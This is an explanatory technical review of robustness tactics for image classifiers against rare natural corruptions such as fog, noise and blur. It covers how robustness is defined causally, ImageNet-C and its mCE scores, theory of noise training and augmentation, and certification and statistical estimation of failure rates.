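# Robustness tactics in deep learning: methods against rare, non-adversarial corruptions and how their claims are tested

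## What a robustness tactic is and how robustness to corruptions is measured

A robustness tactic is a change to a neural network's training data, architecture or optimisation that is meant to keep the network accurate when corruptions such as noise, blur, fog or compression degrade its inputs. A corruption is any change to an input that arises independently of the model and leaves the correct answer the same, such as fog in a photograph of a stop sign. Most of the research concerns image classification, in which a network assigns the object in a photograph to one of a fixed set of classes. Researchers train the network on labelled examples, adjusting its weights step by step to lower the loss, a measure of how far its predictions are from the labels.

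Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training examples, so rare conditions hardly count. Suppose fog appears in 0.5% of the images that a classifier meets, and that the classifier errs on 60% of the foggy images and 5% of the others. Its overall error is

$$0.005 \times 60\% + 0.995 \times 5\% = 5.275\%.$$

Suppose a new method cuts the fog error from 60% to 20%. The total error falls to 5.075%, a drop of 0.2 points. On a test set of 10,000 images, the standard error of the measured rate (the typical size of its fluctuation from one random sample of images to the next) is about 0.22 points, roughly as large as the improvement. About 50 of those images are foggy, and the better model gets 20 more of them right, but nobody would notice this from the overall figure. Cutting the error on clear images from 5% to 4.8% would lower the total by the same 0.2 points, so training to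 minimize average error gains as much from a tiny improvement in clear weather as from a very large one in fog.

### Corruptions as rare values in a chain of causes

A condition can only be rare relative to a distribution, so defining "rare" requires specifying one. Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*, found almost no formal definitions of robustness in the 53 studies they reviewed, so they proposed their own framework. It describes the data-generating process, the chain of causes that produces an image, as a structural causal model, which consists of a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a function for each variable that computes its value from its causes and random noise.

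The chain starts with a task $T$, which separates the concepts of interest $C$, such as street signs, from the environment $E$. The environment consists of appearance factors $E_A$, such as weather and lighting, and distractors $E_D$, such as other objects that block the view. A sensor $S$, with its own noise, lens and position, captures the scene. A rendering step $R$ may compress or otherwise process the result, and the output is the image $X$. The label $Y$ depends on the task and the image.

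Together, these functions and noise terms define a joint probability distribution. In this framework, a low-likelihood corruption is an image for which the environment, the sensor or the rendering takes an improbable value. For the weather, that means a value $e$ with $p(E_A = e) < \delta$, where $\delta$ is a small threshold. An improbable value of $C$ doesn't count, so an unusual kind of street sign isn't a corruption, even though a classifier may well misclassify it.

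As in the fog example, a random sample from this distribution would make a poor test because it would contain hardly any fog. Drenkow and colleagues therefore define a robustness evaluation as a set of experiments on data from a version of the process altered to make chosen rare conditions common. The alteration is what causal modelling calls an intervention, which replaces the function that sets one variable and leaves the other functions alone. A hard intervention fixes the weather at a single value, while a soft intervention gives it a new distribution $p^*(E_A)$ in which, for instance, half the days are snowy. Everything downstream (sensor, compression, final image) then responds as it normally would, and everything upstream is unchanged. By contrast, searching an archive for snowy photographs would also favour the months and places that have snow. The evaluation must also report performance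 on ordinary data separately, so that readers can tell whether a model copes with rare conditions or is simply better in general.

The review defines a robustness tactic as an explicit approach to improving robustness by modifying the data, the architecture, the optimisation process, or some combination. Many general improvements to neural networks also help on corrupted images, but they count as ordinary training if their inventors trained and tested on common conditions and claimed nothing about rare ones. Because the definition depends on what people claim, every tactic comes with an assertion that an evaluation can check. Some studies evaluate robustness without proposing a tactic, and the review complains that others claim robustness without evaluating it.

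### Rare draw or changed distribution?

Drenkow and colleagues distinguish distribution shifts from corruptions using the example of a self-driving car's street-sign classifier. Suppose the developers collected all their images in one region. If the car then moves to another country, the signs, language and landscape are different, so the distribution itself has shifted. A snowstorm in Florida is a corruption, a rare draw from the same distribution as sunshine. An evaluator can make snow common in the test and apply it to every type of sign without changing the assumed distribution of Florida weather.

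Other researchers classify these cases differently. Gojić, Vincan and colleagues (2023), in *Non-adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Methods for Computer Vision*, give almost the same example, a model trained where it rarely snows that encounters a traffic sign in heavy snow, but call it distribution *shift*. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, likewise treat corruptions as covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and labels does not. Their definition also requires that the training distribution contain none of the corruptions in the test.

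Much of this disagreement is about which distribution is meant. Drenkow and colleagues mean the real-world process that produces the data, which can include snow even if the training set has none, while the other two groups mean the distribution the model trained on. The causal framework can accommodate both, since any snowy test is a shift if the process is assumed to give snow zero probability. But then the same test image counts as a rare draw or as a shift depending on an assumption that most papers never state.

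A model that saw a few corrupted images in training can still be tested fairly under the tail definition, but not under the definition of Wang and colleagues. This makes their definition awkward to apply to models trained on images collected in bulk from the web, because those images probably included noise, blur and compression.

### Average case and worst case

Robustness research has a larger branch that deals with adversarial examples, inputs that somebody has altered on purpose to fool a particular model. The clearest statement of the contrast comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They define corruption robustness as

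$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\big].$$

In words: draw a corruption $c$ from the set $C$ according to how often it occurs in the world, apply it to images $x$ with labels $y$ from the ordinary distribution $\mathcal{D}$, record how often the classifier $f$ still gives the right label, and average over corruptions. Adversarial robustness replaces the average with a minimum:

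$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big).$$

Here $\delta$ is a change to the pixels (unrelated to the probability threshold above), and its size, measured by a norm, must stay under a small limit $b$. As written, the formula applies the same $\delta$ to every image, but attackers usually compute a new one for each.

Average accuracy can hide a failure on one corruption that the minimum would reveal. A classifier that gets 90% right under 74 corruptions and nothing right under a 75th still averages 88.8%, but its minimum is 0%. Whether this failure is acceptable depends on how often the 75th corruption occurs and what happens when it does.

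The two kinds of input also differ in origin. An attacker computes the perturbation from the model, whereas fog forms independently of it. Drenkow and colleagues exclude adversarial examples from their definition for this reason. They add that the size limits that make the adversarial problem mathematically convenient don't fit natural conditions. For example, salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, easily exceeds the usual limits. The two properties may still be related. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested adversarial logit pairing, an adversarial defence that attackers had already bypassed, and found that it reduced the rate at which a model changed its answer under small natural perturbations by 41% in relative terms. But a defence against attacks has to be tested on corruptions before anyone can claim that it improves robustness to them.

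### The missing likelihoods

The tail definition is hard to apply because one must know how likely a condition is, such as how often a phone camera produces Gaussian noise of a given strength or how often people take photos through frosted glass. Drenkow and colleagues report that most studies generate their corruptions with software and either don't know the true likelihood or don't examine it. A benchmark corruption might therefore be rare, common, or something no camera would ever produce. Drenkow and colleagues suggest estimating likelihoods from metadata such as time of day, location and sensor calibration, or from measurements of image quality. That would be useful, but it is a lot of work for each new setting.

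In a simulation, the experimenter sets how likely each corruption is. Drenkow and Unberath (2023), in *RobustCLEVR*, rendered scenes of simple geometric objects using a causal model they specified, which let them distinguish four cases: a rare draw from the specified distribution, a shift in that distribution, an input wholly outside it, and an adversarial manipulation of the image. In one experiment, they took six models that learn to divide a scene into objects without labels and trained each one twice, once on 50,000 clean scenes and once on 50,000 scenes where each type of corruption had a 1% probability. They then tested both versions on the distribution with rare corruptions and, separately, on one with a different spread of severities.

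They conclude that the rare corrupted examples generally reduced robustness for every model but one. The figures support this only weakly. On a scale where 1 is perfect recovery of the objects, IODINE's score also fell on clean images, from 0.65 to 0.29, while SPACE's rose from 0.12 to 0.73. Swings that large look more like unstable training than an effect of corruptions. SPAIR's clean score barely moved, but its score under altered gamma (a change to the brightness curve) rose from 0.29 to 0.62. The experiment is more persuasive as a demonstration of method, because an experimenter who knows the probabilities can test the tail and the shift side by side, which is impossible with photographs of unknown provenance.

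### ImageNet-C and its relatives

In practice the field settled on a fixed list of corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C from the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes with about 1.28 million images for training and 50,000 for testing. They wrote software for 15 types of corruption in four groups:

- noise: Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise (from the discrete nature of light) and impulse noise (as from bit errors);
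- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom;
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness;
- digital: contrast, elastic transformation (stretching small regions of the image), pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each type comes at five severities, which makes 75 corrupted versions of every test image. The software varies the corruptions where possible, so no two images get the same fog cloud. The files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image in the Gaussian noise set is also slightly compressed.

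Researchers may train on ImageNet and any other data, but they should not train on the ImageNet-C corruptions, and they should disclose it if they do. Hendrycks and Dietterich explain that the benchmark is meant to measure how models handle *novel* conditions, so training on the test corruptions would lead people to overestimate a model's robustness. For tuning a method, they supply four further corruption types (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation), one per group.

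However, the rule explicitly permits training with other distortions, such as uniform noise. Uniform noise shifts each pixel by a random amount drawn from a fixed interval, while Gaussian noise, one of the test corruptions, draws the amount from a bell curve. The two look much the same, so a researcher can follow the rule and still train a model on something very similar to a test corruption. A strictly held-out corruption neither appears in training nor closely resembles anything that does, and ImageNet-C does not guarantee that its 15 types meet this standard for any given model.

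Studies also often use CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C. CIFAR-10-C applies the same treatment to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and CIFAR-100-C does so for a version with a hundred classes. ImageNet-P measures the stability of a model's predictions. It contains sequences of more than 30 frames, each starting from an ordinary photograph and using one of ten kinds of small perturbation, such as a slight tilt, gradual brightening, or sliding the picture sideways one pixel at a time. In most sequences each frame slightly perturbs the one before, but in the noise sequences each frame adds a little noise to the original.

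ImageNet-C is still used. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), a paper on a new tactic, evaluates on it and on two later collections with different corruptions.

### From error rates to a score

The raw material of every ImageNet-C score is the top-1 error $E^f_{s,c}$, the share of images on which the first choice of classifier $f$ is wrong under corruption type $c$ at severity $s$. Some types are harder than others. Fog hides objects more than a change in brightness does, and Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust for this by dividing by the errors of a reference model, AlexNet, the convolutional network of 2012. The corruption error for one type is

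$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},$$

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values. Papers usually print it as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100 by construction and lower is better.

A model can lower its mCE simply by being more accurate on everything. To isolate the damage that corruption does, the same paper defines a relative version, which first subtracts the error on clean images:

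$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}.$$

The average over types is the relative mCE.

The plain and relative ratios can disagree about whether a newer model is more robust. For example, if a reference model has 43.5% error on clean images and 79% on corrupted ones, and a newer model has 23.9% and 61%, the plain ratio is 61/79, or 77%. The newer model therefore makes about a quarter fewer mistakes on corrupted images. The relative ratio is (61 − 23.9)/(79 − 43.5) = 37.1/35.5, or 105%, so corruption raises the newer model's error slightly more than the reference model's.

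These are very nearly the real averages for AlexNet and for ResNet-50, a 50-layer network from 2015. The published scores for these and three other networks, all trained only on clean ImageNet, come from Hendrycks and Dietterich:

| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE | Mean flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 | 66.9 |
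| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 25.8 | 81.6 | 111.1 | 65.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 | 72.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 | 58.0 |

Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, mCE fell from 100 to 76.7, but relative mCE rose from 100 to 105.0. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the drop in mCE came from better accuracy in general, and that several years of better architectures had left corruption robustness itself almost unchanged.

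That conclusion depends on correcting for clean accuracy by subtraction. Drenkow and colleagues describe another measure from the literature, the robustness score, which divides accuracy on corrupted images by accuracy on clean ones. With the illustrative figures, the older model keeps 21/56.5, or 37%, of its accuracy under corruption, and the newer one keeps 39/76.1, or 51%. Division therefore shows considerable progress where subtraction showed none, and neither method is the single correct one. Relative mCE should also be read alongside clean error, because a model that always gives the same answer loses nothing to corruption and scores close to a perfect zero. A later measure, effective robustness, avoids the choice between subtraction and division by comparing a model's accuracy on shifted data with the accuracy that the trend across many other models would predict from its clean accuracy.

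The table also includes batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network and was introduced to speed up training. It isn't a robustness tactic by the definition above, because nobody proposed it as one, but it lowered the mCE of VGG-19 by more than seven points, as large an effect as that of some robustness tactics.

Two other measures are the flip rate and expected calibration error. The flip rate, used for ImageNet-P, is the probability that a model's top prediction changes from one frame to the next (or, for noise, from the original frame to a noisy one), divided by the same probability for AlexNet. Expected calibration error groups predictions by the model's confidence and averages, over the groups, the gap between that confidence and the share of predictions that were correct. Neither follows mCE closely. VGG-19 has a worse mCE than ResNet-18 but a better flip rate. Calibration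 error doesn't measure accuracy, so a model that is wrong 60% of the time in fog is perfectly calibrated there if its confidence is 40%.

### What the averages hide

The definition of corruption robustness weights each corruption by its real-world frequency, but the benchmark weights its 15 types equally. Drenkow and colleagues object that natural conditions differ widely in frequency and consequences, so equal weights may poorly measure robustness in any actual setting. They are right, but weighting by frequency alone would bring back the problem in the fog example, because rare and dangerous conditions would hardly affect the total. Sensible weights would have to combine frequency with consequences, and these differ between applications such as driving and organizing photos.

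The weights are also not really equal. AlexNet's average error is 56.5% under changes in brightness and 92.3% under impulse noise, so dividing by it makes a point of improvement on brightness worth about 1.6 times as much as a point on impulse noise. Suppose two models start out identical, then one cuts its brightness error by 10 points and the other cuts its impulse-noise error by 12. The second now makes fewer mistakes overall, but the first has the better mCE, because its score improves by 1.18 points and the second's by only 0.87. A different baseline can therefore reverse a ranking. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline would do, even one with 100% error, which is true enough for putting scores on a common scale. The review calls the choice of AlexNet essentially arbitrary and says that it severely limits what the score can show.

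The five severities raise a similar problem. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, applied ImageNet-C style corruptions to another image collection, COCO, and measured how far each level moved the images from their clean originals. One measure was the peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels, where a higher number means a closer match. For spatter (mud or rain on the lens), the step from level 1 to level 2 is about 14 decibels and the next step about 2. For the elastic transformation, levels 1 and 2 measure 14.4 and 12.8 decibels, but level 3, nominally harsher, is closer to the original at 18.7. A second measure, modelled on human perception, shows the same reversal. Becker and colleagues note that these measures describe distortion and do not predict how hard a classifier will find an image. Still, "severity 3"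 doesn't stand for the same amount of distortion in every corruption type, and an average over the five levels combines these uneven steps.

At the highest severity, corruption may not preserve the correct answer. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out severity 5 because the corruption often hides the object, while *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) tests only at severity 5, following earlier work on models that adjust during use. Both report results on ImageNet-C, but their numbers are not directly comparable.

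Scores called mCE aren't always comparable either, because papers calculate them differently. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (2021) uses a plain average of error rates with no reference model. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) sets the reference error at 100%, which amounts to the same thing, and averages over 19 corruption types by including the four originally meant for tuning. Drenkow and colleagues give a formula that divides at each severity separately and adds up the results, which would give the mild levels more weight than the original does. ResNet-50 scores 76.7 by the original definition and about 61 by the plain average, a larger difference than the improvement many tactics claim.

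Robustness tests often apply corruptions one at a time, but real conditions can produce several together. In dim light, a camera lengthens the exposure or raises the sensor's sensitivity, so darkness tends to bring motion blur or noise. *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (2024) criticises the common-corruption approach for testing effects such as blur and noise separately when their causes (lighting, exposure, aperture, sensor sensitivity) interact. Drenkow and Unberath show that combining corruptions can reverse which of two models performs better. With noise alone, SPAIR recovered objects better than GNM, by 72% to 58% on their overlap measure. When noise came last in a chain of dependent corruptions, GNM led by 45% to 37%, probably because the images also had altered gamma, which SPAIR handles badly.

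An alternative to a fixed list of corruptions is to choose them for each domain. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) presents DeepBench, a tool in which the user describes a domain in words and a language model selects suitable corruptions and their parameters from a menu. This makes the test more relevant to the intended use but makes results harder to compare, since two users with different descriptions get different tests. It also doesn't establish how likely each corruption is, because the language model selects them from its general knowledge of the domain and nobody has counted how often the conditions occur there.

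## What mathematical theory shows about noise, augmentation and guarantees

Unlike a benchmark score, which covers only the images tested, a theorem can cover infinitely many inputs if its conditions hold. For corruptions, those conditions are usually the main limitation. Much of the theory concerns Gaussian noise, which is convenient because, unlike fog or compression, it is equally likely to shift an image in any direction.

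### Training with noise as a penalty on sensitivity

One of the simplest robustness tactics is to add fresh random noise to the training inputs. For a linear model, the effect can be worked out exactly. Let the model predict $w\cdot x+b$ for a target $t$, and let the noise $\xi$ have independent components with mean zero and variance $\eta^2$. The squared error, averaged over the noise, is

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[(w\cdot(x+\xi)+b-t)^2\big]=(w\cdot x+b-t)^2+\eta^2\|w\|^2.$$

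The cross term $2(w\cdot x+b-t)\,\mathbb{E}[w\cdot\xi]$ vanishes because the noise averages to zero, leaving the ordinary error plus the noise variance times the squared length of the weight vector. Training on noisy inputs is therefore the same, for noise of any strength, as training on clean inputs with a penalty on large weights, which statisticians call ridge regression.

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, extended the result to neural networks, whose output $y(x)$ is not a straight-line function of the input. He expanded the output in powers of the noise and dropped everything beyond the second order. Two extra terms appear. One is the squared gradient of the output with respect to the input, a measure of how sensitive the network is. The other multiplies the prediction error $y-t$ by the curvature of the output, and it can be negative,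 so it would make a bad penalty. Bishop showed that the curvature term drops out at the minimum of the loss. There the output is close to the average target for each input, so positive and negative errors cancel. For squared error, this leaves

$$\text{loss on noisy inputs}\approx\text{loss on clean inputs}+\eta^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla_x y(x)\|^2\big].$$

(Bishop's own loss has a factor of ½, which also halves the penalty.) In the linear case the gradient is $w$, so the formula gives the exact result again. For the cross-entropy loss, which classifiers normally use, Bishop derived a similar penalty in which the squared gradient is divided by $y(1-y)$.

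The derivation requires small noise, a large data set and a network flexible enough to fit the average target. Robustness researchers often use larger noise. In one experiment discussed below, the noise had a standard deviation of up to 0.4 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

Even in the linear case, where the result is exact, low sensitivity to noise doesn't imply low sensitivity to other corruptions. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Noise with standard deviation 0.1 typically changes a linear prediction by $0.1\|w\|$, because the contributions of different pixels mostly cancel. If the weights are all equal, brightening every pixel by 0.1 changes the prediction by $0.1\sqrt{150{,}528}\,\|w\|$, or about $39\|w\|$, because the contributions add up. That is 388 times as much. Noise training shrinks $\|w\|$, which helps a little with both. But the penalty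 depends only on the length of $w$, so it doesn't favour weights that cancel out when the whole image gets brighter.

### Augmentation as a guess about the neighbourhood

Adding noise is a special case of data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the examples. Chapelle, Weston and colleagues (2000), in *Vicinal Risk Minimization*, gave a general account of it. Ordinary training acts as if the only possible inputs were the training examples themselves. Their method spreads each example $x_i$ over a neighbourhood, described by a probability distribution $P_{x_i}$, and minimises

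$$R_{\text{vic}}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\int \ell\big(f(x),y_i\big)\,dP_{x_i}(x),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss. Augmentation approximates the integral by drawing random copies. A Gaussian neighbourhood with a linear model gives ridge regression again, while a neighbourhood stretched along the direction of a rotation gives training on rotated copies.

The formula keeps the label $y_i$ across the whole neighbourhood, so it assumes that every altered copy has the same correct answer as the original. It also assumes that the neighbourhoods resemble the way real inputs vary. Chapelle and colleagues write that success depends on how well the spread-out examples approximate the true distribution and on how flexible the model is. The method can work with a very flexible model if the approximation is good, or with a poor approximation if the model is restricted. They say they lack a full theory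 of the method.

Their experiments show that the choice of neighbourhood affects accuracy on ordinary, uncorrupted data. On a breast cancer data set with 20 training examples, a linear classifier erred on 6.9% of test cases when all neighbourhoods had the same width and 6.6% when the width adapted to the local density of examples. The best conventional method, a support vector machine, erred on 7.5%. To cover a corruption such as fog, someone has to include foggy images in $P_{x_i}$, since the integral gives no weight to images outside the neighbourhoods.

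### Error rates in noise and the nearest mistake

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, asked whether it is surprising that classifiers fail on tiny adversarial changes, given how often they fail in random noise. Their argument starts with a flat boundary between right and wrong answers, at distance $d$ from a clean image. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many pixels the image has. The noisy image crosses the boundary with probability $\mu=\Phi(-d/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. Solving for the distance gives

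$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

With $\sigma=0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is −2.33 and the nearest error is 0.23 from the clean image. A typical noise vector on a 224 by 224 colour image has length $0.1\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 39. So a classifier that gets 99% of noisy images right still has an error nearly 170 times closer than the typical noisy image. Cutting the error rate to one in a million increases the distance to only 0.48.

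Real decision boundaries aren't flat, but the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies to error regions of any shape. If adding Gaussian noise to an image causes an error with probability $\mu$ below one half, the median distance from the *noisy* images to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, with equality for a flat boundary. If $\mu$ is one half or more, the median distance is zero.

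The theorem doesn't bound the distance from the clean image to the nearest error. A classifier could err only outside a large sphere centered on the clean image, with the radius set so that 1% of noisy images fall outside. Half of the noisy images would then be within about 0.16 of an error, as the theorem requires, but the clean image would be about 39 away from the nearest one. Whether a network resembles the flat case or the sphere has to be tested empirically.

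Ford and colleagues found that, for several networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distance to the nearest error was close to what the flat-boundary formula predicts. They located errors with an attack that follows the gradient of the loss, so the true nearest errors may be closer than reported. A network trained on adversarial examples departed furthest from the formula, with errors farther away than predicted. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, adversarial training made a network more robust to small attacks but not to noise. Robustness to small attacks and robustness to noise are therefore usually linked, but there are known exceptions.

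The link is also with Gaussian noise in particular. The same paper trained Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with noise of up to $\sigma=0.4$ and tested it on corruptions from ImageNet-C. Averaged over the five severities, accuracy rose from 40.3% to 67.5% under Gaussian noise, but fell from 60.0% to 54.0% in fog and from 45.2% to 39.0% under altered contrast.

Those figures come from corruptions applied in memory. The published ImageNet-C files are lightly JPEG-compressed, and on them noise training raised accuracy under Gaussian noise only from 36.6% to 40.3%. Compression that people can barely see cut the gain from 27 points to under 4. For this network, at least, most of the benefit depended on the noise having the exact form used in training.

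### Flat minima and their limits

A more ambitious theory tries to explain why augmentation helps against corruptions that it doesn't contain. Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, base their account on flat minima, settings of a network's weights around which the loss stays low when the weights change slightly. (Some training objectives look for flat minima directly.)

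Their argument begins by matching changes in the input to changes in the weights. Near a given image, a small change to the pixels alters the output in the same way as some small change to the weights would. Suppose an augmentation produces, with nonzero probability density, every image within some radius of the original. A network with zero loss on all of those copies must then also have low loss for a range of nearby weights, which makes the minimum flat. The final step bounds the error on a target distribution $T$, such as corrupted images, for a network trained on data from $D$:

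$$\text{error on }T<\text{loss on augmented data}+\tfrac12\mathrm{Div}(D,T)+\text{complexity term}.$$

A wider augmentation radius lowers the complexity term.

The proofs assume that the network behaves like its linear approximation, that the matrices of derivatives have full rank, that training reaches zero loss and that the network can represent any function. The theorem on flatness compares the least flat zero-loss solutions with and without augmentation, so it does not establish what kind of solution training will find.

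The divergence term is a bigger problem for corruptions. Half the divergence is the largest difference between the probabilities that $D$ and $T$ assign to the same set of images. The set of images that look foggy has probability near 1 in a foggy test and near 0 in clear training data, so the term is close to 1. For a loss between 0 and 1, the bound then allows an error of nearly 100%. Augmentation doesn't reduce this term, because the term compares the test images with the unaugmented training data.

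Yoo and Yoon tested the theory on five augmentation methods. AugMix and PixMix blend images, RandAugment applies randomly chosen standard operations, and DeepAugment and StyleAug use other networks to change an image's appearance. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, AugMix, PixMix and RandAugment sometimes produced copies very close to the original, and training with them led to flatter minima and lower corruption error than training without augmentation. DeepAugment and StyleAug almost never produced such copies on these datasets and gave little or no benefit on corruptions. On CIFAR-100-C, AugMix cut the error from 59.05 to 42.64, while StyleAug raised it to 70.92.

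The ImageNet results fit less well:

| Augmentation | Copies within distance 40 of the original | ImageNet-C error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 69.37 |
| AugMix | 1.13% | 69.34 |
| DeepAugment | 1.10% | 56.68 |
| PixMix | 0.54% | 61.51 |
| RandAugment | 0.34% | 66.88 |
| StyleAug | 0.01% | 75.52 |

AugMix and DeepAugment put nearly the same share of copies near the original, yet one gained 0.03 points and the other 12.69. Yoo and Yoon conclude that denser coverage brings larger gains, but the only result in their table that supports this is StyleAug's failure.

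Measuring distance is also a weak check of the theory's condition, because the condition requires copies in *every* direction around the image. Gaussian noise fills the whole ball around the image, but most augmentations don't. An augmentation with a few adjustable settings, such as angle and brightness, can reach only a thin surface in a space of 150,528 dimensions. Yoo and Yoon name two other gaps: they don't cover methods that also alter the labels, and they don't run a broader range of tests.

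### Guarantees for rotations and other named changes

Instead of explaining a training method, one can take a trained network and prove something about its answers. Randomised smoothing does this by majority vote. It runs a classifier on many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. If that answer has probability at least $p_A$ and every other answer has at most $p_B$, then the vote stays the same for any change to the input shorter than

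$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

When $p_B=1-p_A$, this equals the flat-boundary distance, which is now a guaranteed minimum for the voting classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight version of the guarantee and obtained an ImageNet classifier with 49% certified accuracy for changes shorter than 0.5. That is impressive against an attacker, who can choose the change. But a change of 0.5 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image is 0.0013 per value, a third of one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale, so visible fog is far outside the guarantee.

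Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, extended the guarantee to larger changes by adding noise to a transformation's parameter instead of to the pixels. For rotation, the classifier votes over copies of the image turned by random angles, and the radius is measured in degrees. The proof requires that transformations compose, so that rotating by 10 degrees and then by 5 equals rotating by 15. On a pixel grid this is only roughly true, because each rotation interpolates between pixels. Fischer and colleagues therefore bound the interpolation error and also apply ordinary pixel smoothing to the classifier so that it can tolerate that error.

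In the corrected results, the method certified correct answers under rotations of up to 30 degrees for 85% of MNIST digits and 50% of images in a ten-class version of ImageNet. On full ImageNet it certified only 6%, using an underlying network that was only 38% accurate, and each image took about 100 seconds. These figures rely on an error bound that should hold for about 99% of images. For both ImageNet versions, the bound came from ten randomly sampled angles per test instead of a search over all angles, so the certificate formally covers only random rotations.

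Most common corruptions have no parameter that behaves as neatly as an angle. *GSmooth* (2022), which aimed to extend smoothing certificates to more transformations, noted that earlier ones had handled only simple transformations such as translation and rotation. Certifying a model against snow or JPEG compression would first require a mathematical description of the corruption that a proof can use, and the certificate would then cover only the corruption as described.

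### Estimating how often a network fails

Statistical estimates ask for less. If a tester can generate corrupted inputs at will, the simplest approach is to draw many and count the failures. Suppose 3,000 independent draws produce none. If the true failure rate were $p$, the chance of that would be $(1-p)^{3000}$, which drops to 5% when

$$p=1-0.05^{1/3000}\approx 0.001.$$

The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. The calculation works for a network of any size or structure. But the network must be fixed before the draws, because a developer who adjusts it after each failed test and tries again can no longer claim 95% confidence.

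Estimating a failure rate of one in a million to within about 10% by counting takes some 100 failures, hence 100 million random draws. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) uses multi-level splitting to reduce this number. The technique needs a measure of how close each input comes to causing a failure, such as the gap between the network's highest score for a wrong class and its score for the right one. It draws a batch of inputs, keeps the tenth closest to failure, and copies them. It then shifts the copies randomly, keeping them at least as close to failure as the cutoff for that tenth, and repeats the process with the new batch. Each round multiplies the estimated probability by one tenth, so six rounds get down to one in a million. With 1,000 inputs and 100 random shifts of each per round, that takes about half a million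 runs of the network, though the estimate is rougher than the one from 100 million draws.

If no failure existed, the procedure would run forever, so Webb and colleagues stop it once the estimate falls below a chosen threshold and report zero. That zero is a statistical conclusion and doesn't prove that failures are impossible.

Later work has produced more efficient estimators that use the network's internals. It has also produced a benchmark, *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which compares 229 trained models by the probability that a prediction stays correct under random perturbations, mostly to see which training methods raise that probability. The perturbations stay within a small ball around each image, and the experimenter still chooses the distribution inside it.

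The choice of simulator matters more than the sample size. Suppose a simulator produces dense fog once in 10,000 draws. The chance that 3,000 draws contain no dense fog is $0.9999^{3000}$, or 74%. A classifier that fails on every densely foggy image would probably pass the test, and the bound of 0.1% would be correct, since its failure rate *under that simulator* might be 0.01%. On a coast where dense fog covers one day in twenty, the same classifier would fail at least 5% of the time. More draws would give a more precise estimate of the failure rate under the simulator, but they would not correct for how rarely it produces fog.

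### Why no theorem covers an unspecified corruption

Better mathematics won't remove the need to name the corruption in advance. If a network's guarantees don't cover foggy images, a second network could give the same answers on every covered input and wrong answers in fog. All the guarantees would hold for the second network too, so they can't imply that the first one works in fog.

A guarantee against all corruptions at once isn't a useful goal, because it would have to cover, for example, every image that still shows a stop sign. No formula describes that set of images, and a network that provably classified all of them correctly would already have solved the recognition problem.

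Predicting performance in fog from a guarantee about noise requires assuming that networks trained in the usual way don't behave like the second network. This is plausible, since nobody trains a network to fail in fog, but the Inception model that lost six points in fog after noise training is a reason not to rely on it. Only experiments can show whether the assumption holds for a particular tactic and corruption.

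## Experiments with data augmentation

The simplest way to prepare a network for a corruption is to add that corruption to the training images. Broader augmentation methods mix image changes meant to help with corruptions the network has never seen. Experiments on both measure how far the benefit extends beyond the training conditions.

### Training on blur

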